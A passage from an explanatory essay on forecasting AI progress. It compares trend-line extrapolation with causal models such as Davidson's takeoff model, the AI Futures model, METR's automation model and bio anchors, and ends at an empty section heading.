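Anthropic reported that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. In September OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. Li and colleagues cite another OpenAI figure, that by mid-August its coding agents ran for 3.1 working days for every working day of a human employee.

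None of these figures measures how much faster research has become. An hour of running time counts the same whether the agent achieves nothing or makes a discovery, and OpenAI notes that its staff also had more computing power and still had to steer the work. Anthropic's figure relies on ratings by its own models. A share also can't keep growing 26-fold every five months, because it can't exceed 100%.

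Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of how much automating 26% of the work speeds up research. If that part took no time and the rest went at its usual speed, research would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The real effect could be larger, since AI also helps people with the other 74%, or smaller, if many of the automated tasks are ones nobody would have paid a person to do.

Observers disagree about what such figures mean. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that some people see the beginning of Good's feedback loop, while others see ordinary tools, comparable to modern programming languages or to spreadsheets in place of paper. Both groups would expect AI to do more and more of the work, but they differ over how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next.

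Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate that. They measured capability with Epoch's Capabilities Index and calculated that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point made AI research at least 15% more productive, enough to double research productivity every five points. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimated that the actual gain since the launch of coding agents has been about 9% a point, which doubles productivity every eight points. That is about 60% of the gain needed for acceleration to sustain itself.

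Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation rough, and engineers' impressions of their own speed are weak evidence. But the result fits the steady rise of the index since its change of pace in 2024. It is also compatible with the paper by Chan and his colleagues, because that paper asks what would happen once AI did all the research, while Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop as it is now. They find that the gain per point has recently been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

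Revenue could help close the gap, because better AI brings in money to buy more chips, and more chips make AI better still. In the fuller version of Cunningham and colleagues' model, the strengths of the different loops add together, so they can jointly pass a threshold that none of them would pass alone. The loops that depend on more chips are slower than the software loop, because someone has to build the chips and find the power to run them.

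The feedback might also speed up AI research but not other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from broad ones that are useful across the economy. If the narrow abilities improved much faster, measured efficiency could rise sharply while AI's usefulness in most jobs grew at its old pace. This might happen because those jobs lack good training data or answers that a computer can check.

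AI companies hold most of the data that could settle these questions. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They found no public data on how much companies spend running those systems. Ord would also ask for the generation time, especially for the two main stages of training, because the most explosive forms of growth depend on how far it can fall.

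## How can a forecast be built from the causes of progress?

A trend holds only while its causes keep acting as they have. If a cause is likely to change, a forecaster needs to know how much the trend depends on it, and past values of the trend don't contain that information. The best-known version of this argument is the Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas made in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976).

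Governments at the time tested policies on statistical models fitted to past data, in which unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. It therefore seemed that a government could keep unemployment down by accepting more inflation. Lucas argued that the pattern depended on what people expected. When prices rise unexpectedly, a firm may think that demand for its own product has grown, and hire more workers. If the government raises inflation every year, firms and workers come to expect it, hiring stops responding to it, and the pattern that the policy relied on disappears.

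Lucas accepted that such models could forecast well in the short run while policy stayed the same, but he argued that they couldn't predict the effect of a new policy. To do that, an economist has to model whatever the policy leaves unchanged, such as people's preferences, and work out how people will respond. Similarly, extending METR's trend in time horizons may work well while AI companies keep adding computing power at the usual pace, but it can't predict what would happen if they slowed down.

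### A forecast based on computing power

To build a forecast from causes, a forecaster chooses the causes that matter most, estimates how strongly the result responds to each, forecasts each cause, and combines the answers. The forecaster then estimates the uncertainty of the combined result, usually with a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for every uncertain quantity, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. Errors can build up quickly. If a forecast multiplies four independent factors, each uncertain by a factor of three, the product is uncertain by a factor of about nine, or 81 if all four err in the same direction.

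Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, chose computing power as the main cause of progress. They write the 50% time horizon, Y, as

Y = F(AC),

where C is the number of operations used in training and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. Doubling A has the same effect as doubling C, and forecasters call the product AC effective compute. A improves according to the idea production function, with the computing power used for experiments, E, in the place of researchers:

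dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)E^λ.

If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. If companies also keep the same split between training and experiments, C and E both grow at the rate g of total computing power, and

growth rate of Y = ε(1 + λ/β)g.

Here ε is the percentage rise in the time horizon for each 1% rise in training compute, with algorithms held fixed. The 1 in the brackets represents bigger training runs, and λ/β represents better algorithms. If ε is constant, halving the growth of computing power halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so a doubling that took seven months would take fourteen.

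To check whether ε is constant, the researchers needed AI models that differed in training compute but used the same algorithms, so they chose two families that each come in several sizes, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores and measured Llama's on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does. On logarithmic scales, the points for each family and benchmark lay close to a straight line. When the researchers allowed each group its own starting level, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation in 30 data points.

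The lines flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because all the Llama models trained on the same amount of text, which was relatively little for the largest. Replacing each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss raised the figure to 95%. The slope, ε, was about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute gives a time horizon 2.8 times as long. This is decent support for a constant ε across about four powers of ten, but it comes from only two families.

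The forecast doesn't require separate estimates of ε and λ/β. Whitfill and colleagues divided the past growth rate of OpenAI's time horizons by that of its computing power, then multiplied the result by OpenAI's own projected growth in computing power. OpenAI projects growth at roughly the past rate until about 2028 and slower growth after that. Under this forecast, a one-month horizon arrives in 2033 instead of 2029 at 50% success, and seven years later than on the simple trend at 80% success.

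More distant targets are delayed longer because more of their doublings fall in the slow period. Suppose the horizon doubles every 7 months for 35 months, and every 21 months after that. A target five doublings away arrives on time, one eight doublings away arrives 42 months late, and one ten doublings away arrives 70 months late. An AI's 80% horizon is at least two doublings behind its 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon reaches the same length later and with a longer delay.

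The delays also depend on the shape of F. When the researchers let ε fall as computing power rises, which fits their data slightly better, the delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. The rest of the model is uncertain too. For example, the researchers estimate from their data that algorithms became 3.5 times as efficient each year, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 37 times.

The model's most contestable assumption is that only experimental computing power limits algorithmic progress. This rules out a software-driven intelligence explosion, because adding researchers has no effect in the model. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is contestable and tried adding human researchers to the model. Halving the growth of computing power then slowed the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But OpenAI's staff grew only 1.6-fold a year, and a workforce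 of AI researchers could grow much faster.

Lucas's critique also applies to this model. The ratio between the two growth rates comes from years when computing power was growing fast. If chips became scarcer, companies would have more reason to look for algorithms that save computation, and the ratio might change. It may have changed already, since the model starts from a steady seven-month doubling time, while METR's fit from 2024 onwards gives 89 days. If computing power didn't speed up to match, something else must have contributed, such as the new training in reasoning.

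### Davidson's takeoff model

A larger model can include some of these responses. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asks how long it will take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. He treats this as a distance divided by a speed. The distance is how many times more effective compute it takes to train the stronger AI. The speed is how fast effective compute grows in the largest training run, where

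effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent.

Davidson's best guess for the distance is a factor of 10,000, or four powers of ten. He first considers only human investment. Under that assumption, effective compute grows by about half a power of ten a year, so the transition takes eight years. Modelling investment in more detail lengthens this to twelve years.

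Davidson then adds feedback from AI to its own progress. As effective compute rises, AI takes over more of the work of improving algorithms, designing chips and producing goods. Algorithms and chips then improve faster, and a richer economy spends more on training. If AI automates a share x of tasks, people can concentrate on the others, so output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x). AI may also do its own tasks on a much larger scale than people did, which raises output further until the remaining human tasks limit it. With his best guess for the strength of that bottleneck, output can rise by a factor of up to 1/(1 − x)³. Automating half the tasks therefore multiplies output by between two and eight. With this feedback, the transition takes five years.

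In 10,000 random simulations, the median was about three years. The result was less than ten months in a tenth of the simulations and more than twelve years in another tenth.

| Input | Davidson's best guess | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in operations per dollar from doubling cumulative chip research | 5 doublings | Fit to past data |
| Gain in algorithmic efficiency from doubling cumulative software research | 1.25 doublings | Fit to past data, with a rough estimate of spending |
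| Growth in chip research once investors see AI's potential | 17% a year | Comparison with past booms, such as defence research after 1945 |
| How much unautomated tasks hold up the rest | Gain of at most 1/(1 − x)³ | Weakly relevant economic studies |
| Training compute for AI that can do every cognitive task | 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms | Judgement |
| Distance from 20% to 100% of tasks | 10,000 times | Judgement |

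Davidson moved one input at a time from a cautious to an aggressive value and found that the inputs in the last two rows affect the result most. In another set of simulations, when he lowered the median training requirement from about 10³⁶ operations to 10³¹, the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2034 and the median transition shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7.

Davidson's estimate of the distance depends heavily on judgement. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, took about 300 times as much training as GPT-2, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size might cover the distance. That would be a factor of 300², or about five powers of ten. He also reasons from brain size that if a 10% larger brain adds 5 IQ points, a brain ten times as large adds about 120. That might be enough to cover the distance, and it suggests only about two powers of ten. The forecasting model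 can calculate the consequences of either figure, but it can't be used to choose between them.

One of those consequences is hard to see without a model. If the requirement for full automation stays fixed, a greater distance between that requirement and the weaker AI's makes the transition take longer but end earlier, because the weaker AI arrives sooner and has more time to speed up research.

### The AI Futures model

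The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) focuses on AI research and has three stages. AI first automates a company's coding. It then acquires research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Finally, it improves itself without human researchers.

The same loop runs through all three stages. Coding work and experimental computing power determine how many experiments a company can run. Multiplying that number by research taste gives research effort, which improves algorithms through the idea production function. Better algorithms and more training compute raise effective compute, which improves both coding and taste.

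Once AI has automated coding, further gains in coding help less and less because the company lacks the computing power to run more experiments. An explosion without extra chips then requires research taste to improve faster than ideas get harder to find. This happened in 38% of simulations using values chosen by Lifland, who also worked on the *AI 2027* forecast. In his median case, if only taste improves, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. The AI Futures Project says that only some of the values come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

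To date the first stage, the model needs an estimate of how capable an AI must be before a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The original version measured capability by time horizon, but nobody knows which horizon this requires. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project added company revenue and its preferred measure, coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

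The project also offers a simple version with only three inputs, in which the gain, meaning uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. The wait is then

doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1)/(present uplift − 1)).

Kokotajlo puts the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the target at 20. The table shows the formula's results for his values and some alternatives.

| Present uplift | Doubling time of the gain | Target uplift | Wait |
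|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 months |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 months |
| 2 | 3.6 months | 20 | 15 months |
| 2 | 10 months | 20 | 42 months |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months |

This forecast depends less on the choice of target than one based on time horizons, where plausible targets ranged from six weeks to ten years. But the other two inputs are hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which is probably too low because developers who expect the most from AI are reluctant to join a study that makes them do half their work without it. METR (2026) reported that 30% to 50% of participants also held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Both problems will get worse as AI becomes more useful.

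In a survey of Anthropic's staff, by contrast, the average uplift was 4, up from 1.25 seven months earlier. Taken at face value, this means the gain above 1 doubled every two months. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months, partly because the later survey covered an unusually strong model and partly because he deferred to colleagues who thought progress was slower.

Faster coding also doesn't speed up research by the same factor. METR (2026) uses the formula U = M^β, where M is the multiple by which code output rises, β is the share of researchers' time spent coding, and U is the resulting speed-up of research. If code output rises eightfold and coding takes half the time, research goes 2.8 times as fast. If coding takes 30% of the time, research goes only 1.9 times as fast. The formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work. Amdahl's law assumes that it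 can't, so under that law doing half the job eight times as fast makes the whole job only 1.8 times as fast.

### When is a line better than a model?

The main objection to models like these is that they may forecast worse than a trend line. Every extra cause is another thing the forecaster can get wrong, and the model may still leave out the cause that matters most.

Extending the trend line is sometimes more accurate than modelling the cause behind it. Suppose a forecaster's estimate of how the trend responds to computing power is off by 20%, and the forecast of computing power's growth is off by 30%. If these errors are independent, the model's forecast of the trend's growth rate is typically off by about 36%. If computing power's growth rate halves, the line overestimates the trend's growth rate by 50% of the old rate, while the model's typical error is about 18% of the old rate. But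 if computing power's growth rate falls by only a tenth, the line's error is 10% of the old rate and the model's is about 32%. A model is worth using when the expected change in the cause is larger than the errors from modelling it.

The AI Futures model's revisions show how large those errors can be. The December 2025 version forecast the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did. The AI Futures Project attributes the change mainly to how it modelled progress, and less to new evidence. The old model had neglected diminishing returns to software research and contained a bug in how it estimated AI's help with research. Correcting these problems and making other changes to the treatment of automation added about two years. Including computing power for experiments, which the old model left out, added about one more. The AI Futures Project's *Q1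 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast moved earlier over the following three months, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures model. One of them, which controls whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, can move the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. Its central equation is

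dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α C^ζ S^(1−β),

where S is the efficiency of the software, L is human labour, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI can automate. The factor 1/(1 − f) is the speed-up from Amdahl's law. The share f rises along a logistic curve as effective compute grows, and it never quite reaches 100%.

In the median simulation, AI automates 99% of AI research in 2032. The date depends most on how quickly software improvements get harder to make and on how much more capable AI must become to automate another slice of the work. This smaller model is easier to check, but its inputs are still educated guesses. It probably can't be tested on past data, because AI did so little of the research before 2025.

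Guessed inputs also make it easy to steer a model towards a respectable answer. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which counts sixteen main parameters and fifty additional ones in Davidson's model, suggests that forecasters can do this unintentionally, by reconsidering the inputs when a result looks strange and stopping when it looks sensible. A sensible result may just be one that matches current opinion. The AI Futures Project found it somewhat encouraging that uplift, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates. But its forecasters chose the inputs for all three and accept they may have been biased towards their existing views, although they mostly avoided looking at the results beforehand.

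The objection is a strong reason not to read a precise date off a detailed model. It is a weaker reason to prefer the trend line, which depends on many of the same guesses. Anyone who extends an exponential is assuming that doublings won't get easier, and changing that assumption moved the forecast by 21 years. A model at least makes the assumption visible, so that others can change it.

### Reasoning from the difficulty of a task

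All these forecasts rely partly on measurements of what AI can already do. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that such measurements are a good guide to further progress on tasks where AI has some competence, but a poor guide to tasks it can't do at all. He would estimate the difficulty of those tasks from the computation they need, the training data available and how hard it is to find out whether an attempt succeeded.

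He gives several examples of forecasters who relied too much on the AI of their day. In 2013 the economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that computers could do only what programmers could spell out in rules, but neural networks soon learned tasks for which nobody could write rules. Economists then described AI as a cheap way of making predictions, shortly before it began to write and draw. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do, which left out programming, mathematics and generating images.

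Erdil thinks the economist Daron Acemoglu repeated the mistake in 2024. Acemoglu multiplied an estimate that language models could affect 20% of tasks by an estimate that automation would be profitable for 23% of those, which gives 4.6% of all tasks. Cost savings of about 15% on those tasks imply that AI adds less than 1% to economic output in ten years. Erdil accepts this as an estimate for better versions of existing language models, but he objects that it leaves out everything AI will learn to do in the meantime.

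Erdil uses the human brain as an upper limit on difficulty. It performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a person of 30 has lived for about a billion seconds, so a lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations. The largest AI training runs passed that figure around 2023. AI also has as much training data as a person for most tasks, so on this account it lacks only an equally good learning algorithm.

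Erdil uses thermodynamics to estimate that evolution needed at most about 10⁴⁵ operations to produce human intelligence. He puts the computation used in AI so far at between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations and expects it to grow a thousandfold by 2030. He treats each remaining power of ten up to 10⁴⁵ as equally likely to be the amount needed to find an algorithm for human-level AI. The growth by 2030 would cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 powers of ten, which gives a chance of 16% to 20%. He halves this to allow for errors in the reasoning, which leaves a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He adds that the true chance should be higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

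The figure comes almost entirely from assuming that each power of ten is equally likely, and there is no direct evidence for that assumption. Erdil's examples are also a selection of failures by one method. The other method has failed too, as when the roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain's computing power in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010. In 1999 Ray Kurzweil made a similar forecast for 2029. It is too early to judge that forecast or Acemoglu's.

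The method did better at predicting which tasks AI would master first. Erdil expected scientific reasoning to be easier for AI than perception and movement, for which evolution has given people very efficient algorithms. AI's success with open mathematical problems since then fits this prediction, although feedback is also easy to get in mathematics because computers can check many of the answers.

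### Signs that come before a new skill

Estimates of difficulty are too rough to show that a skill is a year away. To tell when a skill is that close, a forecaster needs a measure that starts to change before the usual test score does, such as the probability that a model gives the right answer.

Suppose the probability of answering a question correctly is 0.1% for the smallest of five models and roughly triples with each step up in size, to 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 10%. On a 20-question test with one attempt per question, the models would average 0.02, 0.06, 0.2, 0.6 and 2 right answers. The first four will usually score zero or one, and the fifth may seem to have gained a new skill. If each model tried every question thousands of times, the results would show the success rate rising steadily from the smallest model to the largest.

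OpenAI used this idea to forecast GPT-4's performance on programming problems before it finished the model. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), researchers measured how often smaller models, trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, solved a set of these problems. They then extended the trend in the average logarithm of the success rate. The forecasts were fairly accurate, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. Performance on multiple-choice tests is harder to forecast because the forecaster also has to predict how much probability the model will give to each wrong answer.

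Snell, Wallace and colleagues tried another approach in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). They found that fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of one task, makes a skill appear in smaller models than usual, and that more examples lower the size threshold further. They fine-tuned small models on varying numbers of examples, fitted a curve to the way the threshold moved, and extended it back to predict the size at which a model should gain the skill without fine-tuning.

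They tested the method on four benchmarks where larger models already did well, basing their predictions only on models that still scored at chance. In some cases they could accurately predict success for models trained with up to four times as much compute. The compute used in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year, so the method gives at most about a year's warning.

Later research has had mixed results. Bhagia and colleagues, in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), trained a series of small models with 1% of the compute of the two large models they wanted to predict. They forecast the large models' loss on each task, then converted it into accuracy. On four multiple-choice tests, the forecasts were within two percentage points for both models. But Lourie, Hu and Cho, in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025),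 reviewed existing data on a wider range of tasks and found that performance followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Small changes to an experiment could also change the trend completely.

A forecaster can check whether an indicator works before relying on it, by setting aside the results of the largest existing models and predicting them from the results of smaller ones. This gives such indicators an advantage over the inputs to the takeoff models, most of which nobody can test yet. The method works only for skills that already have a test.

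## Has modelling the process forecast better than extending the line?

Researchers have checked trend lines against thousands of past outcomes. Most models of the causes of progress have produced only a few predictions that can be checked yet, nearly all of them about AI. The accuracy of trend lines is therefore much better known, though mainly for product costs.

### Testing the line on past costs

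In a backtest, a researcher hides the data after some past date, fits a rule to the earlier data, forecasts the hidden years and compares the forecasts with what happened. This guards against overfitting, in which a rule with many adjustable parts fits random variation in past data and then forecasts badly.

Nagy and colleagues ran such tests on six rules, using 10 to 39 years of data on each of 62 technologies, from beer to transistors. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A rule that makes cost depend on the current year's output, instead of all output so far, did worse over short periods. Adding that rule to Wright's law made long forecasts worse, probably because the extra parameter led to overfitting. A combination of Moore's and Wright's laws fitted the past well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

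Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between the remaining rules, and they grew with the length of the forecast. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two in either direction. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with an expected error of about a factor of five.

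Farmer and Lafond worked out how fast such errors should grow. They took 53 technologies whose costs had clearly fallen and made 8,212 forecasts, each from only six years of data. If a forecaster using their random-walk model estimates the rate of decline from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error (on a logarithmic scale) is proportional to

τ + τ²/m.

The first term comes from new random shocks, which add up over time. The second comes from error in the estimated rate of decline, which repeats every year. With five yearly changes and a 20-year forecast, the terms are 20 and 80, so most of the expected error comes from the estimated rate. With 33 yearly changes, they are 20 and 12. The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the record.

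For forecasts of up to 20 years, the errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts. But the squared errors were about twice as large as expected, because an unusually good or bad year tends to be followed by a similar one. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the formula matched the errors well. Forecasts also improved with longer records, up to the 16 yearly changes Farmer and Lafond tried, as one would expect if each technology's rate of progress is fairly stable. They found no clear bias over horizons of up to 11 years, but beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast.

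Even a stable trend leaves a wide range of possible outcomes. The price of solar modules had fallen by about 10% a year, with a typical yearly deviation of 15%, to $0.82 per watt in 2013. Based on 33 yearly changes, the full formula gives a median of about $0.15 in 2030 and a 95% range from $0.02 to $1.13. Farmer and Lafond estimate about a 5% chance that the price will be higher in 2030 than in 2013.

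These tests probably make extending the line look more reliable than it is. The researchers began with 66 technologies and removed 13 that had not clearly improved, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. They chose which to remove using the whole record, which a forecaster partway through it would not have had. Much of the data also came from published studies of falling costs. The tests do include technologies whose trends changed partway through, and those changes were not large or common enough to make the forecasts useless. But the costs mostly fell by a few percent a year, so the tests provide little evidence about a technology that speeds up its own development.

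### Does it help to add a cause?

Wright's law is about the simplest model of a process a forecaster could use, because it adds one cause, production, to the passage of time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) backtested it on 51 technologies using the true figures for future production, which no real forecaster would have. Even with this large advantage, Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's. The two usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount.

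The reason is that cumulative production is a running total, which smooths out good and bad years. If output grows by 10% a year on average and its growth rate typically varies by 10 percentage points, the growth rate of the running total varies by only about 2.2 points. The total then follows an almost perfect exponential, so a forecaster who knows it has little more information than one who knows only the date.

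This result is weaker evidence against modelling causes than it seems, because production grew steadily in most of the sample, so the cost trend already included its effect. Nagy and colleagues point out that their data contain too few exceptions to tell the two laws apart. The studies that Lafond and colleagues review disagree about what happens when the pace of production growth changes. One found that forecasts based on production were vastly better than those based on time. Another found that costs kept falling exponentially in fields where experience, measured by patents, had not grown exponentially.

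A causal model should do better than a trend line when the cause changes, but errors in its estimates also matter more then. If production starts growing twice as fast, any error in the estimated effect of production adds twice as much to the forecast error each year, which makes its contribution to the squared error four times as large.

### Forecasts that kept expecting a bend

Experts often reject a trend line because they expect a particular obstacle to stop it. Lafond and colleagues noted that academic and professional forecasts, including those of the International Energy Agency, generally assumed that the spread of solar power would slow. One reason was the difficulty of storing electricity for when the sun isn't shining.

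Scott Alexander's blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses a chart by A. E. Hoekstra to compare the International Energy Agency's solar forecasts with what happened. In edition after edition of the *World Energy Outlook*, the agency expected the amount of solar power added each year to level off or even fall, and each time it kept growing. Storage was a real problem, but it didn't stop growth when the forecasters expected it to.

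The United Nations made a similar mistake with birth rates. In countries where the rate was falling steadily, its projections repeatedly showed the decline levelling off soon after the last measurement, but the decline kept going. Births can't fall below zero, so the rate has to level off eventually, and it may recently have done so in South Korea. A forecaster can be certain that a trend will bend and still be wrong for decades about when. Alexander gives first place in his list of such errors to the sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data, which a new model soon exceeded.

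The list contains only failed forecasts, so it can't show how often forecasters who expect a bend are wrong. The same post describes a case where extending the trend would have failed badly. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engine, each of which improved and then reached its limits, and it stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next one. Projecting the previous decade's growth in Spain's economy over the decade after 2009 would also have failed. To compare the two habits fairly, someone would have to collect all the forecasts of a bend before knowing how they turned out.

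### Why might a line beat an explanation?

People who defend extending the line argue that explanations tend to predict trouble too early because they focus on the causes visible today. Most of those causes have visible limits. A chip design can shrink only so far, and a company can buy only so much computing power. These explanations leave out techniques that nobody has invented yet, and usually also the incentives to look for a new technique when an old one stops working.

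The past trend, by contrast, includes the effect of every cause, whether or not anyone has identified it. If new techniques have replaced exhausted ones five times, the trend already includes the effect of those replacements. A forecaster who misunderstands why a trend has continued can therefore still correctly predict that it will continue.

This gives the trend line some weight even against a convincing explanation of why it should end. How much depends on whether the causes that explanation leaves out are likely to keep appearing. The argument works well for a product with many competing makers and several known routes to improvement, but less well when the trend depends on one input that is about to become scarce, or on a population of susceptible people that an epidemic is using up. It also doesn't help predict whether a trend will accelerate, because an unlisted cause can speed a trend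 up as easily as it can keep it going.

### How long should a trend last?

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* suggests that someone who knows nothing about the process use Lindy's law, which is to expect something to last about as long again as it already has. Alexander illustrates this with two geysers. If one last erupted 100,000 years ago and the other ten minutes ago, a passer-by should expect the second to erupt again much sooner. He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which makes the trend about seven years old, and calculates a 22% chance that it will end within two years.

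The calculation is short. Suppose a trend has lasted T years, and someone is equally likely to come across it at any point in its life. The trend will end within another t years only if more than a share T/(T + t) of its life has already passed. The chance of that is

1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t).

For T = 7 and t = 2, this is 2/9, or 22%. The chance of ending within seven years is one half.

To use this formula after learning the trend's age, a forecaster also needs a prior, which is a view, formed before seeing this trend, of how long such trends last. The 22% follows if every order of magnitude is equally likely, so that a total life of 1 to 10 years is as probable as one of 10 to 100 or 1,000 to 10,000. If the forecaster also arrives at a random moment in the trend's life, the result is a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1, in which the chance that the trend lasts at least L years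 in all is 7/L. The median remaining life is seven years, but the distribution's tail is so long that the average is infinite.

Alexander states the rule as an average but then works with the median, which changes the estimated chance of ending. In a Pareto distribution where the average remaining life is seven years, the exponent is 2, and the chance of ending within two years is 1 − (7/9)², or 40%. The starting date also affects the estimate, as the table shows.

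| Trend began in | Exponent | Chance of ending within two years | Median remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 | 18% | 9 years |
| 2019 | 1 | 22% | 7 years |
| 2019 | 2 | 40% | 2.9 years |
| Spring 2024 | 1 | 44% | 2.5 years |

In the last row, a new trend starts at the change of pace that Epoch found in its index. A forecaster who thinks AI progress sped up in 2024 but uses 2019 as the starting date is counting years before the present trend began.

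The rule also doesn't predict whether a trend will slow down or speed up when it ends, because any change in its shape counts as an end. And people don't come across trends at random moments, because a trend attracts attention when it has become dramatic. Alexander recommends the rule only for someone in real ignorance, and says that understanding the process is the best way to judge how long a trend will last. He mainly uses the rule to shift the burden of proof onto anyone who claims that AI progress is about to stop. In his view, they should either offer a model of why it would stop or explain why a seven-year-old trend should end now.

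### Biological anchors and AI 2027

The best-known forecast of AI from its causes is the biological anchors report, which Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, using several comparisons with biology. They ranged from the processing a human brain does while growing up to all the processing animals did during evolution. She then forecast when cheaper chips, larger budgets and better algorithms would make a training run of that size affordable. Her median date was around 2050. Two years later she moved it to 2040, more because she had thought further about the question than because of new events.

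Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) says the Bio Anchors report was right that larger training runs would produce more capable AI, and that it predicted the boom that followed. Drawing a trend line through the AI abilities of 2020 would have been hard, because the field had few measures that lasted more than a couple of years. The report's model of the process was therefore a real contribution.

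Its dates were less successful, largely because one input was wrong. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. Hardly anyone had measured this rate in 2020. Most of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues later collected put the improvement at threefold a year or more. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years cuts the computation needed 16-fold, while a threefold yearly improvement cuts it about 60,000-fold. An error that large in one rate can put a forecast off by years, even if the model describes the right causes.

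Critics object to the biological comparison as well as the rate. Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that we can learn almost nothing about how much computation an AI needs from the amount used by brains or evolution, because AI and biology work so differently. The post *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* disputes even the partial credit that Alexander now gives the report. The median date is still more than a decade away, so nobody can use it to settle the argument yet.

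*AI 2027* made predictions that could be checked sooner. In February 2026 its authors graded those for 2025 and found that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the predictions about what AI would be like were on schedule. At 65% of the scenario's pace, superhuman coders would arrive about 35 months after its publication, in early 2028, instead of 23 months after it, in March 2027.

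The forecasters graded their own work, and a single year is a short test. But their error is small compared with how widely opinions differed when they published. Their accelerating model was too fast on most of its measures. METR's long-run exponential line was too slow on its one measure, time horizons, which were well above the line by early 2026, so neither method clearly forecast better.

### Panels that fell behind

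Another alternative to extending the trend line is to ask people who know the subject for a forecast and let them weigh the causes themselves. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI scores on a set of competition mathematics problems. The best AI could then solve about 7% of them. The forecasters expected about 13% by the middle of 2022, but the actual score was 50%.

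In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked two groups when an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median answer was 2030 among AI specialists and 2035 among superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. An AI reached that standard in July 2025. Knowledge of the field helped in this case, but the specialists' median was still about five years too late.

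Experts are sometimes too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts that, for several decades, put the cost of American nuclear power at about a third of its actual level. They suggest that experts may copy each other or have an interest in the outcome, and recommend using expert opinion alongside trend lines, not in place of them.

Breakthroughs are harder still to predict. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* finds that MIT's magazine *Technology Review* did poorly at picking out coming breakthroughs, and suggests that it paid too much attention to advances in science. A forecaster might do better by following the steady improvement of components such as chips and lasers, and asking which new products they will soon make affordable. The forecaster would extend a trend line to estimate a component's future price, and use a model of the product to work out how low that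 price needs to be.

### When better forecasters do worse

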